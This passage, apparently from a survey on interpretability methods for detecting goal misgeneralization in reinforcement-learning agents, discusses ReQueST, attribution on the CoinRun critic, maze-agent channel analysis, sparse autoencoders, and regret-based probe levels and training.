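- **Uncertainty**, measured as the disagreement among four reward networks trained with different random seeds.
- **Novelty**, measured as the distance from trajectories that already have labels.

The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward networks train on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. In these experiments, the "user" was a program that had access to the true reward.

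One task was to move a point around a square, reaching a goal region and avoiding a trap. The reward model started with a few demonstrations, which contained neutral states in the lower left and good states further up and to the right, inside the goal region. The model extrapolated that going past the goal, further up and to the right, was even better, so the first trajectories that maximized predicted reward ended in the upper right corner. After the user labelled these trajectories as neutral, later ones gathered inside the goal region.

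As one would hope from input optimization, the highest-scoring input showed a mistaken goal, a direction instead of a place, before an agent had pursued it. By the end, the reward model recognized every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. When Reddy and colleagues instead collected labels only from real play in the training environment, the final agents failed 75% of the time. Those agents started near the goal in training, so they rarely encountered the trap, but they started near the trap in the test.

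However, the task was very simple. Each state was just two coordinates, so there were no images to distort. Reddy and colleagues also set $\lambda$ to zero and let the search jump from the starting point to any position in a single move, so it could reach places that real play in the training environment hardly ever reached. The reward-maximizing trajectories made the error visible, but the method didn't need them to correct it. Leaving them out didn't hurt performance, whereas leaving out the uncertain ones did.

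In the video game Car Racing, where the states are 64 by 64 pixel images, the search at first returned incomprehensible trajectories even when $\lambda$ was high. Reddy and colleagues had to start each trajectory from a real frame and restrict how the next frames could develop. Performance was best when they required every later frame to match the learned model's prediction from the car's actions. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward then showed the car driving along the road and taking a turn, and those with the lowest showed it leaving the road as quickly as possible.

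These two tasks conflict. Finding a misgeneralized goal requires states that differ from training, because the intended goal and the proxy agree in the training states. But the further the search moves from familiar images, the harder the results are for a person to interpret. Reddy and colleagues found that the best value of $\lambda$ depended on the task. When they tested the navigation agents under training conditions, ReQueST did no better than learning from real play, so its benefit in navigation came from reaching unfamiliar states.

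### Apples, cliffs and the cost of a simulator

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tested ReQueST in a three-dimensional world with data and feedback from real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent had to eat three apples without falling off a cliff or, in another version, touching dangerous blocks. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the environment to provide data for the simulator. One contractor then spent 10 hours drawing curves to rate each moment of the simulated videos. Of the 700 videos, 500 showed random actions, 100 showed actions chosen to maximize the predicted reward, and 100 showed actions chosen to minimize it.

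In the cliff version, the agent ate two apples on average and had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than an agent trained with a standard method. The standard agent ate all three apples but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to.

The reward model in this experiment shows how a maximal-value input can look right when the goal is wrong. The contractor based the curves on how close the agent was to the nearest apple. An agent that maximized this reward would walk up to an apple and stay there without eating it. Rahtz and colleagues knew this and added a bonus by hand for moments when a nearby apple suddenly disappeared. Someone unaware of the problem would probably see an image of a large apple in front of the agent and conclude that the model rewarded eating apples.

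If the dangerous blocks weren't visible in the first frame, the simulator also "hallucinated" them in arbitrary places, so the researchers had the agent start where it could see them. An object in a simulated video may therefore come from the simulator and be unrelated to what the reward model rewards. Rahtz and colleagues had hoped to check an agent's safety by running it in the simulator, but concluded that theirs wasn't coherent or accurate enough.

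They also explored the simulator with a keyboard while a graph showed the predicted reward. This let them check, for example, how the reward model responded to an apple behind a closed gate. Exploring by hand is slower than an automatic search if one has no idea where to look, but it lets a person try a specific combination of objects.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of human play with ReQueST's optimized trajectories in Car Racing. The human trajectories were more varied, scoring 25.64 on a diversity measure against 14.38 for ReQueST's. The resulting agents also earned higher returns, although the evidence was weak ($p=0.06$). Optimizing one 50-step segment took over three minutes, so the 75 segments needed for the best ReQueST model took about four hours of computing.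 A person produced enough material in five minutes of play.

For training a reward model, then, the automatic search may not be worthwhile, but it may be more useful for finding unexpected goals. Some optimized trajectories reached situations that the human player never visited. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these were probably rare situations that an agent needn't prioritize. But a misgeneralized goal may affect behavior only in rare situations, and a person tends to explore the ones that already seem important. The researchers suggest starting with human play and then adding a few rounds of optimization.

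### Imagined states with extreme values

The learned models so far served to test or correct an agent. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024), in *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?*, used one to train agents on four Procgen games, including CoinRun. Their agents first played for a million steps on 200 levels and then trained for another million steps in a learned simulation. In one version, the researchers occasionally altered an imagined state $s$ by gradient ascent on

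$$\bigl(V(s)-V(s_0)\bigr)^2,$$

where $s_0$ is the state before the change. The square means that the value can move in either direction, as long as it moves far. They describe the effect as suddenly introducing or removing goals or obstacles. On average, they changed one state in each imagined sequence.

Training in the simulation helped in CoinRun and Caveflyer, where rewards are rare. Most of that benefit came from the simulation itself, since altering the states, by this method or two others the researchers tried, beat ordinary simulated play only very slightly. In the other two games, Chaser and Plunder, simulated training helped little and sometimes made the agents forget what they had learned.

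This is close to the search one would want to run on Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, since it optimizes a critic's output inside a learned model of the same game. But Franceschelli and Musolesi measured game scores and didn't analyse which objects the search added to CoinRun levels. The "goals" they describe appearing may not be coins, because if a critic responds to end walls, the search could raise the value by adding a wall instead.

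Scoring generated environments by the reward an agent actually earns in them avoids relying on a critic. *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Everett, Cobb and colleagues, 2019) did this with a VAE that generated whole racetracks and maps. The search found a track with sharp, unexpected corners where an agent consistently crashed and earned a reward of 0.13, and a simple, roughly rectangular one where it earned 0.99. In a resource-harvesting game, it found a map that cut the reward from an average of 0.61 to 0.05. A low reward doesn't show why the agent failed. The racing agent might have been pursuing a wrong goal, but more likely it couldn't take the corners.

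### What can a missing object prove?

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always next to the end wall, so a generator trained on them would probably encode "coin and wall" as a single feature. A search through this generator would then most likely return both, even though the real CoinRun critic responded to the wall and not to the coin. Restricting the search to plausible states therefore brings back the ambiguity of the coin-and-wall example.

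The same can happen with a feature such as colour. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the grass or the road in Car Racing, their agents still drove fairly well, but when they changed both, performance dropped sharply. They think the reward model had probably learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. A simulator that had produced only grey roads and green grass could hardly have revealed this, whichever trajectories were searched.

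One solution is to train the generator on more varied data than the agent was trained on. Reddy and colleagues did this with handwritten digits: the classifier could initially get labels only for the digits 5 to 9, but the generator had trained on all ten. For CoinRun, one could freeze an agent trained on ordinary levels and train a generator on levels with the coin in random places. The search could then produce a wall without a coin if the critic gave it a higher value. Someone still has to choose what to vary, though, and the search was supposed to help when nobody has a good guess. Varying many things at once would require less of a guess than moving the coin, but would make the generator harder to train.

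If the high-value images from such a generator show a bare wall, the coin may be missing because the generator failed to reproduce it, not because coins have no effect on the critic's output. A plain VAE can omit a coin as easily as the ball in Pong.

The weighted loss of Rupprecht and colleagues fixes this only for objects that affect the agent's output. If the actor ignores coins, their pixels get almost no weight, and the agreement term doesn't penalize leaving them out either. Coins might then disappear from all the images, including those with low values. The bare wall would correctly show that the actor ignores coins, but it wouldn't show whether the critic still responds to them.

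One useful check is to pass real frames with coins through the encoder and decoder and see whether the coins still appear. If they don't, a missing coin in an optimized sample is uninformative. Another is to compare how often coins appear in random and optimized samples from the generator. If coins appeared in 30% of the random samples but only 3% of the optimized ones, with enough samples to rule out chance, the search would be selecting against something correlated with coins. Similar percentages would suggest that coins have little effect on the value. The same comparison would help with an object that appears unexpectedly often, like the empty oxygen meter in Seaquest.

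## Real observations and attribution

The most conservative search uses only frames recorded from an agent's play. Researchers pass every frame through the network and keep those with the highest scores. The score doesn't show which objects in a frame mattered, so researchers also use attribution, which splits the network's output into contributions from parts of the image or from internal units.

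The 2020 team that got only clouds of colour from pixel searches on CoinRun had much more success with attribution on real observations. They found detectors for coins, buzzsaws and enemies in the same network. Yet the agent ignores coins when someone moves them, so this network is a good test of how far attribution can reveal a goal.

### Finding the objects that a network detects

The team sampled a few thousand frames of play and looked at the third of the network's five convolutional layers. This layer has 32 channels, each of which produces a grid of numbers covering the image, so every position in every frame has a list of 32 numbers. The team stacked these lists into one large table $M$ and applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which looks for two smaller tables such that

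$$M\approx WH,\qquad W\ge 0,\; H\ge 0.$$

Each row of $H$ is a recurring combination of channels, and $W$ gives the strength of each combination at each position. Since no entry is negative, the combinations can't cancel each other out, which makes them easier to interpret as separate objects.

For each combination, the team found the frames and positions with the strongest response, cut out image patches there, and wrote a label by hand. One of the 16 combinations showed coins. Others showed buzzsaws, the ends of platforms, the corners of boxes, or long walls facing left.

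Patches like these can hide part of what a combination responds to. The CoinRun character always stays in the centre of the frame, so the same channels can respond to different things at different positions. When the team picked the best frame separately for each position, they found that the coin combination responded in the top left corner to a small square rather than to coins. The 2018 version of the game paints this square white when the character runs right at full speed.

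### Dividing the value among the objects

A network may detect an object without using it to estimate value. The critic's output is $V(x)=F(A(x))$, where $A$ computes the activity of the chosen layer and $F$ is the rest of the network. A simple attribution method estimates what the critic uses by multiplying each unit's activity by the gradient of $F$ with respect to that unit. This gives the wrong answer if the unit's effect levels off. For example, if $F$ rises by 1 as a coin signal goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at a signal of 2 is zero, so the coin gets no credit for the increase it caused.

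The team used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from no activity to the actual activity:

$$\text{attribution}(x)=A(x)\odot\int_0^1\nabla F\bigl(\alpha A(x)\bigr)\,d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example the average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the signal of 2 gives the correct answer of 1. In general, the attributions sum to $V(x)-F(0)$, the difference between the value of this frame and the output when the layer is inactive. In practice the team averaged the gradient at ten points along the line.

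They then separated the positive and negative parts of the attributions and applied NMF again, this time to those parts. This favours objects that affect the value over objects that merely produce a lot of activity. With only four combinations, they got coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent and enemies moving right. The contributions were very concentrated. In one frame, ten position-combination pairs accounted for more than 80% of the total.

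In the toy critic $V=0.3+a\cdot\text{coin}+b\cdot\text{wall}$, attribution returns exactly $a$ and $b$ for a frame that contains both a coin and a wall. It could therefore distinguish networks for which a search of recorded frames would return identical pictures, as long as the layer represents coins and walls separately.

### Coins and buzzsaws that weren't there

The team also used attribution to explain the critic's mistakes. To find these mistakes, they calculated the advantage estimates that PPO uses in training and picked out time steps where the estimates were unusually high or low. At these steps, either something unexpected had happened or the critic had misjudged the situation.

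At one of these steps, a background shape that looked like a coin raised the value from 95% to 98%. At another, the value fell from 94% to 85% for a single time step, mainly because the network misidentified the character as a buzzsaw. The character was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background. A real buzzsaw was also in view but contributed less to the drop. The team called these errors hallucinations. They were too brief to affect the agent's actions.

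Attribution was harder to interpret on such unusual frames. When the false buzzsaw appeared, most of the combinations had large positive and negative contributions at once, and a significant part of the total was not attributed to any of them. The team suggested that rare frames have little influence on the factorization, so the combinations may not suit those frames.

"Understanding RL Vision" also examines some of the agent's failures. In one, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air. The agent had no memory, so it moved too far to the right and couldn't avoid the saw when it reappeared. This explains why the agent lost a life, but it isn't evidence about the agent's goal.

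Filtering for surprises can only find errors that cause surprises in the recorded levels. In ordinary CoinRun, a critic that responds to the end wall instead of the coin makes good predictions, because the coin is always next to the wall. If the coin were moved, the same critic would wrongly predict a reward at the wall.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, saw something like this in the actor of a CoinRun agent they had trained. The agent could ask an expert for help when it was unsure which action to take. In levels with moved coins, it rarely asked when it came across the coin. It asked most often at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin.

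### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

Attribution can produce a convincing picture that has little to do with how the network works, so the 2020 team checked theirs by editing the network. Let $v$ be the combination of channels that detects buzzsaws. They changed the next layer's weights so that it first multiplied its input by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^{2}},$$

which removes whatever part of the activity lies along $v$ and keeps the rest. If $v$ really carries the information about buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into them but otherwise play as before. The team made a second edit for enemies moving left and tested each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed because of each hazard:

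| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Both edits had the intended effect. The extra collisions with enemies moving right are less surprising than they look, since enemies can turn round.

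The edit only partly blinded the network to buzzsaws. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them, far more than the edited network did with visible ones. The team couldn't get much beyond 50% blindness by this measure without damaging other abilities, so the network must have had ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the one found by attribution.

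These edits are the strongest evidence that the detectors affect the agent's behaviour, but they covered only hazards. An agent has to avoid buzzsaws whether it is seeking the coin or just running right. The team reported no such edit for coins, and one would probably have revealed little on ordinary levels, because an agent that runs to the end will touch the coin even if it can't see it.

### Does varied training make a network readable?

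The third layer was much easier to interpret than the others. It detects objects, and CoinRun's level generator randomizes how objects are arranged. Earlier layers seemed to have memorized a few colour patterns, and later layers mixed objects in ways that were hard to decipher. This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis, which predicts that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a particular level, such as colours or objects, if the training data vary enough at that level, and won't otherwise. They reasoned that a network can memorize a narrow range of situations but has to learn features that work in general to handle varied ones.

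To test this, they trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated the features of each network, judging whether a feature picked out the same objects consistently and whether its effect on the value made sense. These are averages over both networks and, for the ratings, both researchers:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
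|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

In a network trained on 100 levels, the predicted value rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorized how many steps remained. The features it used for this often responded to irrelevant background objects.

The ratings were rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The researchers didn't see the number of levels while rating, but they could partly guess it from how smooth the value graphs were. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They therefore called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". They didn't expect diversity to guarantee interpretable features, because a feature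 also has to be useful for the task.

A network can also have interpretable features and still have a wrong goal. All these networks were trained on levels with the coin at the end, and adding more such levels does not distinguish the coin from the wall as the goal.

### A coin detector in an agent that ignores coins

For the 2020 network, the attribution tool displayed a coin detector that raised the value. The researchers who had moved the coin for their own agents also tested this network, using weights the 2020 team had released. Like their agents, it ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin unless it bumped into it by accident. It would have been natural, but wrong, to conclude from the attribution that the agent was pursuing coins.

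Part of the explanation is that the attribution was for the value output, and a critic can respond to coins while the actor just runs right. But contributions to the value are also hard to interpret when objects always appear together. The 2020 team gave an example to explain why buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions would predict equally well on every training level, but a person looking at the attributions would think the second had learned that walls are bad.

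In both versions the coin would still raise the value if it appeared by itself. That needn't be true if the network responds to the combination. Take a critic that adds $c\cdot\text{coin}\cdot\text{wall}$ to a constant. For a frame with both objects, integrated gradients gives the coin

$$\int_0^1 c\,\alpha\,d\alpha=\frac{c}{2},$$

and the wall gets the other half. The tool would show a coin with a clearly positive contribution. In a frame with a coin but no wall, the coin's contribution would be zero.

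The researchers who had moved the coin saw something similar when they ran the tool on the 2020 network in their modified levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. Instead of one combination of channels for coins, there were several with many coins among their example patches, some together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers considered these results somewhat inconclusive, since the network was sensitive to coins in a way that seemed to depend on the context.

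The 2020 team's lead researcher agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the new analysis:

- The network had trained on the 2018 version of CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares. The frames were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the position of the coin.
- The researchers had used the modified levels both to choose the combinations and to calculate their contributions. The original coin detector might still have raised the value a little but not enough for the factorization to select it. Choosing the combinations on ordinary levels first would have tested this.
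- A smaller contribution could mean that the early layers detected the moved coin less strongly, or that the later layers gave the detector less weight. It was probably a mixture of both.
- Example patches show only the strongest responses. One combination had buzzsaws in all its patches but often responded to platforms without any. Similarly, a combination that gives coins only a small weight might have coins in most of its patches.

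The velocity squares may be especially relevant because the coin detector also responded to the white square. The 2020 team had released networks for both versions of the game, so researchers could repeat the analysis with matching frames.

Langosco and colleagues used a simpler kind of attribution on their own agents, trained on the Procgen version. They took the gradient of the value with respect to each pixel and blurred the result. The signs often made little sense, with buzzsaws sometimes appearing to raise the value, so they looked only at the size of the contributions. The end wall stood out consistently and the coin only occasionally. From these maps they concluded only that the wall seemed more important and that the coin might still matter somewhat. Their comparison of average values with and without a coin was clearer evidence.

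The agent trained by Trinh and colleagues may not represent coins, at least near its output. They trained two helper networks to detect when the agent should hand control to the expert. The network that received the game's images triggered a handover in 11.4% of time steps when a coin was visible and never when there wasn't one. The other network received only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer. It triggered a handover in 6.1% of time steps with a coin in view and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges.

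Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation doesn't capture the coin. This is plausible, but coins were often on ledges in the training data, so asking near ledges was a good strategy, and the helper might have ignored coins even if it could detect them. The result also doesn't contradict the 2020 team's finding of a coin detector, which was in an earlier layer of a different network. An agent could detect coins in an early layer and discard the information before choosing an action.

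### Reading the policy of a maze agent

Attribution for a value output does not explain the actor, so some researchers have studied the actor directly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained. During that agent's training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right.

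In about 5,000 mazes, the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that looked close, even after the researchers accounted for the length of the path. They conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts.

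"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" reports that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the cheese. Replacing these channels' activity with activity from another maze changed the mouse's most likely action at the deciding square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse to the corresponding spot in the maze. Moving the cheese there worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

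These channels may only encode where the cheese is, much as the buzzsaw detector encodes the presence of a buzzsaw, rather than represent a goal. Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference in activity between the same maze with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it couldn't see any. Adding it didn't change how often the mouse chose the cheese. These results fit a channel that carries information about the cheese's location better than one that makes the mouse want cheese more.

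*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network. When the cheese was in its usual region, high total activity in channel 121 meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. Someone who had seen only such mazes would label the channel "cheese is up". When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes where the channel was highly active, but this usually took it towards the corner and away from the cheese. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese at the bottom right raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%, which showed that the channel was partly responsible for the wrong behaviour.

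Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an action. In one maze, with the cheese at the bottom left, the map mainly highlighted the top right, and the agent moved right with 69% probability. In another, the map strongly highlighted the area near the cheese, but the agent moved away from it towards the corner. A saliency map can show that the cheese affects a decision without showing whether it attracts the agent.

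Trim and Grayston also found no channel in the first layer that responded specifically to cheese. But the cheese did stand out when they grouped the positions by their activity across all 64 channels. So a network can represent an object even if no single channel does, which is another reason to be careful about concluding that an agent can't see coins.

### Dictionaries of features

Sparse autoencoders are a newer way to find such distributed features. Like NMF, they rewrite a network's activity as a sum of recurring patterns, but the dictionary of patterns is usually larger than the number of units, and only a few patterns are active at once. A typical one approximates the activity $x$ by

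$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i\alpha_i u_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,$$

and training minimizes $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i\alpha_i$. The second term keeps most of the strengths $\alpha_i$ at zero.

Results on game-playing agents have been mixed. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, trained sparse autoencoders on 24 agents that played Ms. Pacman. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features, of which roughly 70–85% never became active. One active feature was strongest when the player left the bottom right corner after collecting a power-up, and it discouraged moves back towards that corner. Another seemed to have two unrelated uses, heading for a power-up and chasing a ghost. DuPlessie couldn't explain why the autoencoder hadn't separated these uses when it had plenty of unused features.

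*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that, in an agent for a box-pushing puzzle, single channels captured every interpretable feature found by sparse autoencoders about as well as the autoencoders did, or better. The network had only 32 channels at each square, so there may have been little to disentangle.

The most careful naming procedure comes from robotics. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, studied networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Other researchers had named features by looking at the episodes in which they were active, and had classed at most one in ten as general. Ahmed and colleagues instead fixed a list of possible names in advance, such as "gripper near the bowl". If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of moments when a feature is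 active and $\mathcal{X}$ the set when the name applies, they required both

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|\mathcal{F}\cap\mathcal{X}|}{|\mathcal{F}|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{|\mathcal{F}\cap\mathcal{X}|}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

to reach a minimum, first on the episodes used for naming and then on new ones. For features that stood for a decision, they also held the feature at a high value while the robot ran. In one network, this raised the share of movements in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92% for 12 of 14 kinds of movement.

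*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that some features in robot policies are selectively associated with failures in which the policy hallucinates a state, and others with success. Such features could help explain failures like the false buzzsaw.

Testing a name on new episodes would not have corrected the coin label in CoinRun, though. If the coin and the end wall always come into view together, "coin" and "end wall" have the same precision and recall on every new level from the usual generator. Telling the two names apart requires levels that show one without the other.

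## Procedurally generated probe environments

An automated search can look for levels that separate objects which always appeared together in training. It varies the settings the game uses to build a level, such as the positions of the walls and the cheese in a maze. The agent can play every candidate level while a person watches. The game's own code draws the frames, so the search can't return coloured noise or objects invented by a learned simulator. Watching the agent can also reveal goals that a still image can't show, such as "move right", which is easy to recognize when an agent runs past a coin and keeps going.

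### Searching for a level

In one of the games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a level consists of a 13 by 13 plan of walls, a starting square for the mouse and a square for the cheese. The search has no gradients to follow, so it works by trial and error:

1. Propose a level, either a new one from the generator or an altered copy of a level found earlier.
2. Let the agent play it.
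3. Score the result.
4. Keep the level if its score is among the highest so far, and return to step 1.

The most elaborate version in the paper stores 4,096 levels and makes each altered copy with 12 random edits, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse. The researchers used this loop for training, so their agents kept changing while the search ran. To examine a finished agent, one would freeze its weights and run the same loop.

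What the loop finds depends on the score. Write $V(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect from the start of level $\theta$. Maximizing $V$ finds levels on which the agent does well. The alternative is to maximize regret,

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

which compares the agent with the best possible policy for that level. Regret is zero when the agent plays the level as well as anyone could, and it is large when the agent leaves reward uncollected.

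### One maze with the cheese in different places

Suppose a mouse has learned to take the shortest route to the top left corner and stay there. Reaching the cheese gives one point and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.999, cheese that is $d$ steps away allows a best possible return of $0.999^{d-1}$. Now fix the walls and the mouse's starting square, with the corner 12 steps away, and move only the cheese:

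| Position of the cheese | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corner | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0 |
| One step away, on the route to the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One step away, off the route | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 steps away, off the route | 0.981 | 0 | 0.981 |
| In a square that walls cut off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search for the highest return puts the cheese right in front of the mouse, on the mouse's route to the corner. The mouse collects the cheese by accident, and an observer would probably conclude that the cheese was its goal. A search for the highest regret also puts the cheese next to the mouse, but off its route. The mouse then walks away from cheese it could have reached in one step and settles in the corner, which makes its goal fairly obvious.

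Searching for the lowest return can't separate the last three rows. If the cheese is out of reach, every agent gets nothing, so the level provides no information about the agent being tested. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that when the search selected training levels for low return, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents also didn't learn to play ordinary levels well.

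One could also score levels by the critic's estimate instead of the agent's actual return. If this mouse's critic had learned to predict a reward in the corner, a search for its highest estimate would start the mouse right beside the corner, wherever the cheese was. The critic would also greatly overestimate the return for the last three rows, so the gap between its estimate and the actual return would be another useful score. Unlike regret, though, this gap would also be large on the unsolvable level.

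High regret doesn't prove that an agent has a wrong goal, since a mouse stuck behind walls would also leave cheese uncollected. One still has to watch the agent or measure its proxy reward. The researchers couldn't cleanly define a proxy reward for their version of Keys and Chests, so they counted the keys the mouse was carrying. The test levels had only three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting too many.

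When only one thing varies, one can try every possibility instead of searching. The researchers took a single maze with 122 free squares, placed the cheese on each square in turn, and coloured the square according to the agent's average return. The resulting map shows where the agent does and doesn't find the cheese. Some agents did well on most positions but failed on others. A search that reported only the worst level would reveal one of these failures but not how many there were.

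### Letting the agent choose between two objects

Calculating regret requires a correct reward for every level, but the probe levels Brown and Young used don't need one. They put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Twelve agents each learned to reach one of these objects. The researchers then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects, adding 96 agents for a total of 108. They trained another 190 agents on sequences that included mazes with a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward. The probe mazes added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each of the 298 agents played 100 episodes with every pair, more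 than eight million episodes in all.

Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices with a rating system from chess. Every object $A$ gets a score $u_A$, and the agent should choose it over $B$ with probability

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(u_A-u_B)/400}}.$$

A lead of 200 points, for example, corresponds to a 76% chance. Such scores can only describe reasonably consistent preferences. No set of scores fits an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. The agents' preferences were mostly consistent, since the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, leaving out near ties. This is a substantial result because nothing in training had required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never seen together.

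Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Agents generally favoured shape over colour, but their preferences varied widely with the object they were trained on. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. So varying only the shape and assuming that colour doesn't matter wouldn't be safe.

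Because early goals can persist through later training, objects from earlier training are also worth testing. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. A tester who knew only about its latest training would have had no reason to put a blue diamond in a probe maze, and would have missed part of what the agent pursues.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

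Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from the list of objects it had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million weights. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each stage of training raises the target object's value to a fixed level, spreading the increase over the target's features.

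Suppose all features are equally easy to learn and start at zero, and training stops when the target's value reaches 1. Training on a red diamond gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamond. If the agent then trains on a red cross, it already values that object at 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only another 0.5, split equally between red and cross. The agent ends up with 0.75 for red, 0.5 for diamond and 0.25 for cross. An agent trained only on the red cross would have 0.5 for cross.

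Brown and Young saw the same three effects in their real agents: the shared feature became more valuable, the old feature kept its value, and the agent learned less about the new one. In the simplified example, the agent even prefers a red diamond (1.25) to the red cross it has just trained on (1).

In the full method, $\phi$ lists the target's features, $w$ contains the ten numbers, and a stage that runs to completion changes them from $w_0$ to

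$$w=w_0+\frac{\tau^{-1}-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi.$$

The number $\tau^{-1}$ is the value at which training stops. The table $S$ describes how quickly agents learn about each feature and how training on one feature affects the value of others. In the example, $\tau$ is 1 and $S$ has no effect.

The researchers fitted one set of 57 constants, including $S$ and $\tau$, to all 298 agents. The method then predicted the preferred object correctly 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% when they ignored how often the agent reached neither object. On the first measure, a version that considered only the last stage of training scored 77.28%, so earlier training matters. The order of the stages seems to matter less, since a version that ignored it scored 87.10%. These percentages come from the agents the researchers used for fitting, but the method's average error rose only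 from 0.151 to 0.153 on training histories it hadn't seen.

Researchers could use such a predictor to help choose which objects to put in a probe maze before running the agent. So far it works for one type of network, one kind of maze and a fixed list of colours and shapes. It also assumes that the values of features add up, so it can't represent an agent that assigns high value to red crosses but not to red objects or crosses in general.

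### Training on the levels with the most regret

If a search can find levels where the agent pursues the wrong goal, training on those levels should help correct the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies this idea in theory and in three grid worlds. Ordinary training maximizes the agent's average return on levels from a fixed generator. In minimax regret training, an adversary instead chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent tries to keep that regret low.

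Suppose 1% of the levels are distinguishing levels, on which a mouse that heads for the corner gets nothing. On average, it loses at most 0.01 points per level compared with a perfect mouse, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce either mouse. But an adversary that can choose the levels will choose only distinguishing ones, and the corner-seeking mouse then loses almost a full point on each.

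The proof that this prevents goal misgeneralization relies on the adversary being able to choose any levels the agent meets after training. The agent's regret on those levels therefore can't exceed the most that the adversary can cause. A policy that plays every level perfectly has zero regret, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of zero, the agent's return will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of these levels.

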